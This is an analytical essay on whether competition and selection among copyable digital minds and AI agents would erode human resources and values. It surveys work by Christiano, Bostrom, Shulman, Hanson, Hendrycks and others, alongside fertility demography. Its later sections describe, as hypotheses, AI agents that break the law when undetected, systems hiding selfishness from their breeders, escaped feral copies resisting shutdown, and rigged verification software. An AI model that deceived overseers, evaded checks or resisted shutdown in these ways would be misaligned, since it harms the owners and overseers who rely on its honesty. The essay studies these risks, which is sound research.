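Christiano's 2013 argument was about values as well as survival. He guessed that humanity's combined long-term interests, judged by his own values, would be perhaps 10 times worse than those values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. So he expected to like most of what patient people would do with the future if they inherited it.

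Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, disputes each premise of this argument, starting with the idea that patient people have roughly the right values. Religious and political fanatics care about the far future too. Crawford uses the replicator equation to model a population with three groups: 1% are far-sighted people with good values, who spread at a rate of 1.5; 0.2% are fanatics, who spread at 1.8; and the rest care mainly about the near term and spread at 1. The group with good values rises to just over 20% of the population and then declines. When it peaks, after eight or nine time steps, fanatics are about half the population, and after 20 steps they are 99%.

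These rates are invented, and Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to outgrow everyone else permanently. One variant of the model supports Christiano. In it, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and otherwise spread at 0.8, for an average of 0.92. A group that spreads steadily at 1.5 overtakes them all. The model does establish that patience can't decide a contest between two groups that are both patient.

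Crawford also questions whether patient people would gain the most influence. Someone who cares about the next million years has more reason to fear an irreversible mistake, and may doubt her own values enough to wait. Meanwhile, a politician who thinks only about the next election can pull out of a climate treaty and affect the world for centuries. This is a serious gap in Christiano's argument, which treats concern for the future as a reason to act, though it can also be a reason to hesitate while less careful people decide.

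Finally, far-sighted people with good intentions could still fail to build AI that shares their values, or could lock in values that they would have rejected after more thought. Crawford concludes only that nobody has a principled way to put a probability on a bad future.

### Which human wants the argument protects

Most people want things other than influence over the distant future. Christiano considers a case where an AI with 1% of resources devotes all of them to long-run influence, while humans devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI's share of influence then rises to about 9%. He regards this as a one-time gain, which a majority might win back by taxing savers.

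If people set aside a tenth of their wealth once, at the start, and never touch it, the other nine-tenths may still disappear. Suppose a woman owns $1 million of land that yields 2% a year. She puts $100,000 of it into a trust for the far future and leaves the rest to her family. The trust never sells any land, but the family spends 3% of its wealth each year and sells land to cover the difference. After about 220 years, the trust owns more than the family does. After 1,000 years, the family's $900,000 has shrunk to $41.

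Christiano's argument applies to the trust. By his standard, the woman's far-sighted values would succeed even if the trustees were AI systems and the money paid for happy digital minds, with no humans involved. The argument doesn't apply to her descendants, who wanted good dinners and a house by the sea. Christiano says that most of what people want today is likewise about what happens to them in the near term. To keep their land, the descendants would have to live within their rent, or live under laws that stopped them from selling.

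## The case for limiting who may copy, and how often

Laws against selling land could keep it in families, but they would not limit the number of digital agents or affect which digital lineages replaced others. Bostrom thinks that if competition would otherwise eliminate playful, conscious lives, people can prevent this only by controlling evolution. He doubts that they could stop joyless competitors from ever arising, so he favours changing the conditions that determine who leaves the most successors.

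In the earlier example, a conscious worker who needed 10 watts lost out to an unconscious one that needed 9.9. A tax on unconscious workers equal to the price of 0.1 watts would let both survive. Bostrom prefers such taxes, combined with subsidies for conscious minds, to a ban, because unconscious machines may be much better at some jobs. He sees no need to get rid of them as long as they don't take over the resources conscious agents live on.

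Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Carl Shulman have also defended limits on reproduction. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They expect that societies would soon restrict the practice, perhaps by rationing permits or by making parents post a bond that covers the child's needs. If such rules would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce this quickly, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that can.

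### Licences, taxes, bonds and reserves

A limit on copying acts most directly on population growth, one of the four channels through which humanity's share can still shrink. In the model with ten human landowners and an upkeep of 0.05 per copy, a government that wants 25 copies instead of 100 can issue 25 licences or charge a yearly tax of 0.05 on every copy. The table assumes that the copies own themselves and that the tax revenue goes to the humans.

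| | Copies | Output | Spent on upkeep | Humans' income | Left to the copies | Humans' share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 9% |
| 25 free licences | 25 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 29% |
| Tax of 0.05 per copy | 25 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0 | 29% |

With free licences, the copies are as well off as the family of copies that limited its own numbers, and could also buy 1% of all the land every year. Free licences protect humanity's share of the population but leave digital lineages with enough money to buy human property, if the owners are willing to sell. The tax leaves the copies with nothing to spend on land. A government could get the same result as the tax by auctioning the licences each year.

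Either policy makes the landowners poorer. Even with the tax revenue, their income falls from 5 to 3.75, because there are only a quarter as many workers. But a human who owns no land gains, since the wage rises from 0.05 to 0.1, which is just enough for food.

The type of limit matters more as minds get cheaper to run. If upkeep falls to 0.005, unlimited copying leads to 10,000 copies, while a quota still allows 25. A fixed tax of 0.05 per copy limits the number to about 83. An electricity tax that doubles upkeep allows 2,500, because the tax on each copy falls along with upkeep.

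Rules based on the number of minds have a loophole, though, because they don't limit how fast each mind runs. An owner with 25 licences could run each mind 260 times as fast as a human, like the tiny upload that Hanson sketched, and get the work of 6,500 human-speed minds. Humans would still make up 29% of the population, but they would be competing with all of that labour.

A bond affects who owns the land as well as how many copies exist. To support 25 copies forever, the bonds would have to yield 1.25 a year, which is the rent on half of all the land. If the copies come to own that land, the rule itself will have transferred half of humanity's resources to digital lineages. If the land instead goes back to the humans who posted it once a copy shuts down, they lose nothing permanently. Rich owners could then post bonds for many copies, so the bond would protect new minds from destitution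 more reliably than it limited their number.

The most direct way to stop property from changing hands is to reserve some of it for humans. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources, such as 10%. They consider the case stronger for a much lower minimum of a quadrillionth of the accessible universe per person, which adds up to a thousandth of 1% for ten billion people.

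A reserve lasts only if its owners can't sell or mortgage it. It also doesn't protect humanity's share of the population, since copies could fill the other 90%.

A government could influence the mix of digital lineages by licensing only those that respect human property, or by taxing different kinds of mind at different rates. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the rules, including when they design their successors. They ask whether engineering consent in this way is wrong, noting that many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be loyal.

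### When one country holds back

Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a single highest authority for the whole world, could make such limits last. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) includes among a singleton's powers the ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that was self-enforcing. It could leave most of life alone and step in only when something threatened its basic laws.

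His objection to local limits is that selection would start again at a higher level. A country that restricts copying produces less than it could, so countries without limits outgrow it. A government that expects to fall behind may abandon its limit before that happens.

While the economy is growing, this could happen quickly. If two countries start with equal output, and one doubles its output every month while a limit on copying makes the other take two months, the cautious country has 1.5% of their combined output after a year. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson predicts that if most governments are slow to accept emulations, the new economy will grow in the few places that welcome them, and those places will soon dominate the world.

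Bostrom's objection is weaker after saturation. The country with a limit can no longer fall behind in growth, and if nobody sells or conquers its land, its share of resources stays the same. However, it has less to spend on defence. In the model, a country with the tax has 3.75 left after upkeep, while an equally large country without a limit has 5, so the country with the tax is safe if attackers need to outspend defenders by more than a third. Local limits are therefore much more likely to last where defence is easy, although a country must first get through the growth period with enough land to be worth defending.

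### Copies that owners want to hide

Any limit that works also makes breaking it profitable. At a wage of 0.1, a hidden copy earns its owner 0.05 a year after upkeep. If inspectors find one hidden copy in a hundred each year, the fine has to exceed 5, or 100 years of upkeep, to make hiding unprofitable. Hanson told io9 that minimum wages for emulations would create the same problem. Employers would be more eager to use hidden copies the further the legal wage rose above the market wage, and the government might need draconian enforcement.

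A total ban would be the most tempting to break. Without copies, the wage in the model is 0.16, so the first illegal copy earns more than three times its upkeep. This supports Hanson's preference for accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, over trying to delay or segregate them, though his own reason was that total wealth would rise. Marquette Today's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence?* (2025) gives Prohibition as a classic example of a ban that worked badly where a tax might have done better. But a tax high enough to cut the number of copies from 100 to 25 is just as profitable to evade as a quota of 25, so taxes are easier to enforce only if they are milder.

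Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including privately owned computers. This is partly for the minds' own sake, since an owner could otherwise imprison or mistreat them unnoticed. To protect privacy, a digital mind could do the inspection. It would search a computer, report whether it found a crime, and erase its memory of everything else. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

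Nobody has built such an inspector, and it would need access to every machine it was supposed to check. An emulation that used 16 watts would draw about as much power as a light bulb. Inspectors could notice a secret city of such minds by its electricity use and heat, but they could easily miss a few in a basement.

### Clans that accept deletion

Some groups of copies might limit their own numbers without any law. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He notes that many people already hold views that could make such sacrifice acceptable. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought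 that she dies.

Workers who accepted deletion would be much more productive. A programmer could save a copy of herself at her most alert, run it whenever a short task came up, and delete it when the task was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. Hanson told io9 that even for a full working day, an emulation that ended after eight hours would need only a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that rested for the other 16.

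A superorganism could also experiment on itself by training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeping the best and deleting the rest. To recover the cost, it would have to keep the improved worker from making so many copies that wages fell to subsistence. Software companies depend on copyright to limit copying, but members of a superorganism would limit their own because they shared its aims. In the model, a clan that behaved like a single seller would stop at 25 copies.

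That restraint would break down once a rival had equally good workers, as it would for any single seller. Emulations that refuse deletion may be unable to afford their hardware, because at subsistence a superorganism that is even modestly more productive can outbid them. So the willingness to be deleted that lets a clan limit its numbers can also make it a more dangerous competitor.

War could make this much worse. Shulman imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might treat it like its daily deletions and replace the lost members on captured hardware.

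Deletion also complicates what a licence should cover. A firm with 25 licences for running copies could replace every worker every eight hours, creating 27,375 copies a year without ever running more than 25 at once. Humanity's share of heads would be the same as if the 25 workers lived for centuries. A government that cared about short lives would have to limit how often owners made copies, as well as how many ran at once.

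Superorganisms could enforce limits on others too. A state could staff its police with copies of one trusted officer, perhaps one for every resident, and regularly replace them with the original saved copy so their loyalties didn't drift. Two countries that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. Each inspector could raise an alarm independently, but only through short public messages that couldn't carry secrets. The inspectors would also revert to their saved copies after each inspection, so neither country would learn anything useful for an attack. Shulman thinks scaling this up could produce a singleton.

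Hanson doubts that shared values can hold together a group so large. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, and suggests that keeping values aligned gets harder as groups grow. Copies also have to adapt to different jobs, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. A clan that keeps going back to one saved copy therefore loses much of its ability to innovate.

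He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its way. That would keep the copies orderly, but it wouldn't limit their number, because anyone who could pay could still make more. Contracts can therefore replace a superorganism more easily for organising work than for enforcing restraint across the whole world.

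### Agreement with or without a world state

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad. The term excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as parties competing for votes.

If people can avoid such a future only under one of Assadi's three conditions, its probability is at least

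P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have failed. Someone who thinks each condition has an even chance gets a minimum of 12.5%. To get below 1%, she would need to give each about an 80% chance. Assadi doesn't defend any particular number, but he shows that people need quite confident beliefs about the distant future to dismiss the danger.

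A world government could form peacefully if national leaders gradually gave up power to international bodies. These bodies now depend on incentives. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power but withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons. A new religion or ideology could also unite the world. Someone in the year 600 trying to predict who would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires but not Islam, which didn't yet exist.

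Conquest is the other route. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi thinks a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% to something like 95%. But the country that grew fastest would probably be one that didn't limit copying. It could impose limits after winning, but competition might already have changed what its leaders wanted.

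We can't tell from history whether either route is likely. The largest political units have grown from bands to empires and superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a small fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

Separate powers might be able to limit copying without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the system themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. But limits on copying may be harder to enforce, because a government may not be able to tell that a rival is running a million extra minds, while a fisher in Alanya could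 see when somebody had taken her spot.

Assadi discusses two obstacles to agreement that would remain even if every government were rational. A government may have information it can't safely share, such as where its nuclear weapons are. It may also doubt that a rival will keep its word once the agreement has made that rival stronger. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they cheated. They could also build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement automatically, but each side would have to trust a machine that its rival had helped to make.

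Software that counted copies could be secretly rigged, and the profit from unlicensed workers would give countries a reason to try. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest were asked to write software that would appear to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons but could secretly be fooled. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Assadi also warns that if future AI systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from reading their own code than we learn from brain scans.

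### Rules that outlast their makers

A limit on copying would have to last a very long time. If the model's government lets its quota lapse, just two doublings take the number of copies from 25 back to 100. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), which Assadi cites, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that digital institutions could keep rules stable for very long periods.

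Written constitutions can't reliably preserve a rule, because writing loses some of what the drafters meant, and the successors who interpret it often want something else. Assadi expects AI systems to do better on both counts, because they could preserve complex values and need never die of old age and hand power to successors who disagree. They could also respond to physical threats to the computers that store them. Bostrom and Shulman add that exact copies of a mind committed to enforcing a law could make that law permanent, whether it protected minorities or kept a tyrant in power.

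A permanent limit on copying is also frightening, because a government able to find every hidden copy could probably find every dissident. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that under a worldwide totalitarian state, rulers would never see a better way of life abroad and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even keep them in power, since banning all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. Bostrom himself acknowledges that a singleton would increase the risk of permanent global oppression.

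Stagnation would do much more harm if a world government stopped technical progress early, while most of the gains were still to come, than after saturation, when output has stopped growing anyway. Tyranny would be terrible at any time. In a footnote, Assadi suggests that coordination between countries may be a more promising goal than a world government. He also doubts that anyone can do much about the problem, because deliberate efforts to resist competition will probably fail if it really does shape history.

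Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the desire to reverse them. A limit on copying can leave later generations more freedom if it starts low, because they can raise it whenever they like but could lower it quickly only by deleting minds that already exist.

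## Does reproduction run to subsistence? Evidence from human fertility

Nobody would have to enforce a limit on copying if most agents chose to leave few successors and their descendants kept doing the same. The best available evidence on whether such restraint lasts comes from industrial countries, where people have had smaller families for generations while getting richer.

Malthusians think low fertility is temporary. People who have more children than their neighbours leave more descendants, and if those descendants also like large families, people who want small ones will eventually be a minority. Hanson thought in 1994 that small minorities who want exceptionally large families might come to dominate the population. He doubted that outside culture could prevent this forever, because families differ in how readily they accept values from strangers, and those that resist a fashion for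 small families will leave more descendants.

Critics reply that richer people have had fewer children for generations. Caplan wrote on Econlib that, for biological humans, the Malthusian model had been "a colossal failure for centuries". But he thought the model would work once people could copy minds like software.

### The demographic transition

In a demographic transition, a country goes from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, so the population grows quickly until birth rates fall too. Spolaore's *Modern Fertility* reports that before 1790 women had an average of 4.9 children in England and 5.8 in France. Economists tend to attribute the later decline to industry, education and better health, while demographers and anthropologists put more weight on the spread of new social norms.

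Women worldwide had almost five children each in 1950 and now have about 2.2, according to bne IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026). The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives a rate of 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. It also reports that women average fewer than 2.1 children, the replacement level that keeps a population constant without migration, in more than half of all countries, and fewer than 1.4 in nearly a fifth.

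Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that world fertility has probably now fallen below replacement. They estimated separate trends for 236 countries and found that 219 were negative and none was levelling off. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*), while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

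Wealth can't be the whole explanation, because the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect that richer and better-educated people will come to have more children than poorer people in the same country, though still too few to replace themselves. Their tentative explanation is modernity itself, which makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have no children.

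### Selection for savers

The classic model behind the Malthusian reply comes from *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990). In this model, natural selection acts on people's preferences, and population size depends on their behaviour. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

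People in this equilibrium also give future generations the same weight as their own. They save at the "golden rule" rate, which gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that their discount rate then equals the population's long-run growth rate. Both rates would be zero after resource saturation, which supports the earlier argument that a lineage bred to copy would also save.

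The largest sustainable population need not be destitute. According to Collins, the model predicts low population density and high capital per person in harsh environments, because selection there favours people who work and save. If families need full barns to survive the winter, the land can't support a larger population with less food stored per family.

Collins also points out that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires. Selection may not have had time to work, or other influences may be stronger. We can't work out from an equilibrium model how many generations the change would take.

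### Would large families bring growth back?

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, tried to estimate when a reversal would happen. Heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between people. Most estimates of the heritability of fertility from twin and family studies in countries that have completed the transition are between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish women, it was close to zero before the transition and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it, perhaps because differences in how much people want children matter more once they can choose.

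Collins and Page took the UN's forecasting method and replaced one part. In the UN's version, fertility in countries past the transition fluctuates around a long-term average. In theirs, it changes every five years by

f_next − f = (h²/g)(θ − f)

where f is the average number of children per woman, h² is heritability, set at 0.3, and g is the number of five-year steps in a generation, set at six. θ is the average family size from a child's point of view. If one woman has no children and another has four, the average woman has two, but every child grows up in a family of four. So θ is larger than f whenever family sizes vary.

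Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which θ is exactly f + 1. Apart from random shocks, fertility therefore rises by 0.3/6, or 0.05 children, every five years. A country at 1.5 children per woman would return to 2.1 in 60 years.

Their median forecast for world fertility in 2095–2100 was 2.21 children per woman, compared with 1.82 using the UN's method. They forecast a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion. The difference was largest in places that had finished the demographic transition. In Europe, for example, they forecast fertility of 2.46 instead of 1.83.

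Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, replied that children's tendency to resemble their parents is not enough to guarantee long-run population growth. They first examined whether high-fertility groups keep having large families. They used surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births. In all but two of these countries, each new cohort of women had fewer children by age 30. In India, fertility had fallen in all 16 groups of women defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence.

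They then built a model with two types of women. Let F_H be the average number of daughters of a high-fertility woman and p the fraction of those daughters who keep her habits. If the daughters of low-fertility women always stay low, the high-fertility group multiplies by pF_H each generation. It shrinks if

pF_H < 1

even when F_H itself is well above 1. The low-fertility type can't sustain itself, so the whole population eventually shrinks too.

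The total population can fall even if some daughters of low-fertility women switch to high fertility. In their example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom also have high fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to high fertility. These rates imply that the population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, even though high-fertility women settle at about three-quarters of it.

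### Why the two models disagree

In Collins and Page's equation, weak inheritance slows the rise in fertility but never reverses it. Even at a heritability of 0.1, women would have 0.1 more children each generation. The equation uses a Poisson distribution, which always includes some large families, and it has no term for a general decline in how many children people want. Arenberg and colleagues object that if this were right, fertility in rich countries should have been rising for the past half-century. In their own model, a high-fertility group can lose too many of its children to other ways of life, or its members can start wanting smaller families.

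Collins and Page acknowledged assuming that no new lifestyle would push births down further. They gave one example of something that could, virtual reality attractive enough to change how people interact. But they thought people who kept having large families despite contraception and paid work for women might also do so despite later changes of the same kind.

World fertility has since fallen to about 2.2, already the level that Collins and Page expected at the end of the century, which supports Arenberg and colleagues' caution. This suggests that culture can lower fertility much faster than selection raises it. It doesn't refute the heritability of fertility, because the UN's method also failed to predict the fall, and much of the fall happened in countries where the two forecasts are the same until the transition ends.

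In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson finds it suspicious that selection did not visibly restore fertility during the centuries when the ancient Greek and Roman empires declined. This is a puzzle for anyone who expects fertility to recover quickly.

Some researchers still expect a reversal. Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, use a model in which parents try to pass on their identity, and find that religious groups that have many children and lose few members eventually make the world's population grow. But when they divide Americans by race instead of religion, the projected total shrinks. The racial version starts from lower birth rates and assumes smaller differences between groups, so whether the forecast shows growth or decline depends heavily on such choices.

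### How many children have to stay?

The retention rate, p, affects a group's share differently from its size. Let F_L be the average number of daughters of everyone else, and suppose nobody joins the high-fertility group from outside. If pF_H is greater than F_L, the group's eventual share of the population is

(pF_H − F_L)/(F_H − F_L)

and otherwise it is zero. In the table, high-fertility women have three children each, or 1.5 daughters, and everyone else has 1.5 children, or 0.75 daughters. All the daughters survive to adulthood.

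| Daughters who keep the habit | Group's growth per generation | 1,000 women become, after ten generations | Eventual share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +50% | 57,700 | 100% |
| 90% | +35% | 20,100 | 80% |
| 80% | +20% | 6,200 | 60% |
| 67% | 0 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 60% | −10% | 350 | 20% |
| 50% | −25% | 56 | 0% |

At 60% retention, the group shrinks by a tenth each generation but still ends up with a fifth of the population, because everyone else shrinks faster. If it started at 1%, its share would rise twentyfold. So the total population can fall, as Arenberg and colleagues predict, while its mix shifts towards people who want more children, as Malthusians predict. But the Malthusian forecast of subsistence also requires the total population to grow until it strains the available resources.

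### The Amish and the Hutterites

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who limit their use of modern technology, are near the top of the table. Young Center's *Amish Population Profile, 2025* (2025) estimates their population at 410,955 in June 2025, about 10,045 more than a year earlier. According to Penn State, Amish women have 6.1 children on average, and about 85% of people born Amish stay Amish. Hardly anyone joins from outside. Amish America's *Study* describes research that counted 154 converts in nearly a century.

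With about three daughters per woman and 85% retention, the Amish should multiply by roughly 2.6 per generation, or 3.2% a year if a generation is 30 years. They numbered about 250,000 in 2010 and have grown by about 3.4% a year since then. The increase in the latest year was only 2.5%, which could reflect the start of a slowdown or rough estimates. Even at 2.5%, they would outnumber today's US population of about 340 million in some 270 years.

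Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, found that in Ohio's Geauga settlement, about 30% of the children born around 1928 left the church as adults, but only 5% of those born around 1967 did. Hanson's argument about resisting outside values would lead us to expect this rise in retention, though one settlement over 40 years can't establish that selection caused it.

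Family size has fallen in some communities and hardly changed in others. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) reports that fertility in the same Geauga settlement fell roughly in step with the national rate. Amish America's *Lancaster County Amish* reports that fertility in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, hardly changed in almost 100 years, even as fewer and fewer men farmed. According to the same article, women among the Hutterites, a related group who live in communal colonies, had 10.4 children on average if they married in the 1950s and 4.8 if they married between 1985 and 1995.

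A group with such large families can lose many of its children and still grow. At 4.8 children per woman, the Hutterites would need to keep only about 42% of their children to maintain their numbers. But their birth rate fell by more than half in little more than a generation, and another fall of the same size would leave them near replacement. Parents also aren't the only influence on family size. Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors' social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, found that neighbours' social attitudes predict how many children a woman has among the Amish of Holmes County, Ohio.

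These groups also live inside a rich economy that buys their goods and hires many of their men. They are good evidence that a high-fertility minority can increase its share of the population for decades, but they can't show whether its members would keep having six children as land and work ran short.

### When a copy inherits everything at once

A human child keeps some of its parents' habits and takes about 30 years to have children, whereas a copy of a digital agent starts with all the original's values and could make another copy within hours. Applying the human models to digital agents is extrapolation, because nobody has observed a population of them choosing for themselves how often to copy.

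If the models carry over, p starts close to 1, and the losses that hold back human groups nearly disappear. Copying also takes less time than human reproduction. Suppose one agent in 1,000 seeks to be copied and its line doubles each generation, while the others only replace themselves. After ten generations, its line makes up just over half the population. That takes 300 years if a generation lasts 30 years, but less than four days if it lasts eight hours, provided someone supplies the hardware and electricity.

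Hanson thought the world was changing too fast for human evolution to catch up, but selection among copies might be fast enough. This is the best reason to think that modern parents' restraint in having children is a poor guide to how much copyable minds would limit their copying.

Faster copying also makes errors accumulate faster. Suppose one copying in 1,000 removes an agent's wish for more copies. At three generations a day, half of all unbroken lines of copies would have lost that wish after about 230 days. This matters little while the agents that still have the wish are doubling in number, but in a crowded world their growth advantage may be small. If they outgrow the rest by 1% per generation, the wish must survive more than about 99% of copyings for them to keep any lasting share of the population. If it survives 99.9%, they would end up with about 90%. Making every copy from one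 saved original would avoid most of the errors.

A copy can also change its mind after it starts running, as children do under the influence of friends. A copy that runs for eight hours has little time to hear other views before it copies itself, but one that runs for a century has more time than any human.

As long as owners decide how many copies of an AI system to run, though, its own wish for more copies makes little difference.

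## Will AI systems evolve by natural selection or be bred by people?

Suppose a company runs a million identical copies of an AI system this year and two million next year. Humanity's share of the combined population of humans and AI agents falls, even though the system hasn't evolved and none of the copies tried to replicate. The share keeps falling as long as digital agents have a higher net growth rate than humans, whether or not the agents differ from one another.

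For selection to change what digital agents value, the agents have to differ in their values, copies have to inherit the differences, and the differences have to affect which agents leave copies. Human owners could then lose their property even if the number of agents stayed constant. For example, a landowner who lives on rent relies on agents to farm her land, keep the accounts and protect her title to the land. If agents that cheat leave more copies than agents that don't, most of the agents she employs will eventually be cheats.

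### The agent with fewer scruples

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between states will produce this kind of change. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

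He expects AI to meet all three conditions. Companies and armies will want agents for different jobs, so agents will vary. Developers build new versions on old ones and imitate their rivals' successes, so traits will persist. Agents that are more useful, or only seem more useful, will attract more users. None of this requires an AI system to copy itself. Web browsers don't copy themselves either, but Internet Explorer fell out of use, and Microsoft built its successor on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

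Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own kind spread at the expense of others, with or without selfish intent. For example, a male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for sparing such cubs disappear.

In his scenario, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law for profit when it won't be detected. Its company grows faster, and competitors adopt the design. Companies also stop checking their agents' work after months without a mistake, because checking costs money. They then give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and companies that hold back lose business to them.

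For this to happen, selection has to override what developers and regulators intend, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination between countries could prevent that. Selection also has to favour selfishness over cooperation, which is doubtful even in his own example. Having more options helps the less scrupulous agent only if customers can't tell it from an honest one, because people usually prefer a bookkeeper they know is honest.

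### Dogs, cats and strays

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies, often killing any that attack people. Many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

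The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. A population is more Darwinian if parents pass on their traits faithfully but not perfectly, if small changes have small effects on success, and if success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. On this scale, most computer viruses are a marginal case, because some spread more than others but they don't mutate. AI development also looks marginal. Engineers replace whole designs at once, and companies borrow so freely from one another that lines of descent get tangled. Above all, the people who choose which systems to develop and sell can foresee some of the results.

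"Domesticated" here means only that humans control reproduction. Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Human control can also be partial, as with house cats, most of which choose their own mates.

This is a convincing objection to simply inferring that competition will make AI systems selfish. But how much it should reassure human owners depends on what the breeders select for. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition, partly because of regulation. But airlines lose a lot of money when people die. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am that contributed to its bankruptcy. A company whose agents quietly took 0.1% of other people's land each year would profit from it, and the victims might not notice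 for decades.

An AI system that understood what its breeders wanted could also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call this argument circular, because a system must already be selfish before it has any selfishness to hide. Their objection is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it is less persuasive if selfishness first arises in training, because breeders who judged by appearances would then keep the systems that hid it best.

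Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems went feral, reproducing without human supervision and competing for many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off. They add that highly intelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution, which would again not be blind. That would do little to reassure human owners, since the systems would be choosing successors for their own purposes. And if many lineages planned separately, those whose plans led to the most copies would still become more common.

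Cadotte (2026) notes in *Evolutionary AI Control* that a feral population can persist on copies that escape from an authorised one, even if it could not sustain itself. Suppose 100 copies escape each week, and each stray leaves half a successor on average before someone deletes it a week later. The strays would die out without new escapes, but with 100 a week their number settles at 200. If the authorised population doubles and twice as many copies escape, it settles at 400.

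### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The three think such systems may soon emerge from current trends. In their abstract, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment.

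One reason for alarm is how fast AI systems could evolve. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which publicised the paper, points out that they could inherit what their predecessors learned and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. According to Stuff, the three researchers argue that a language model could predict which abilities it needs to survive, then find code that supplies them.

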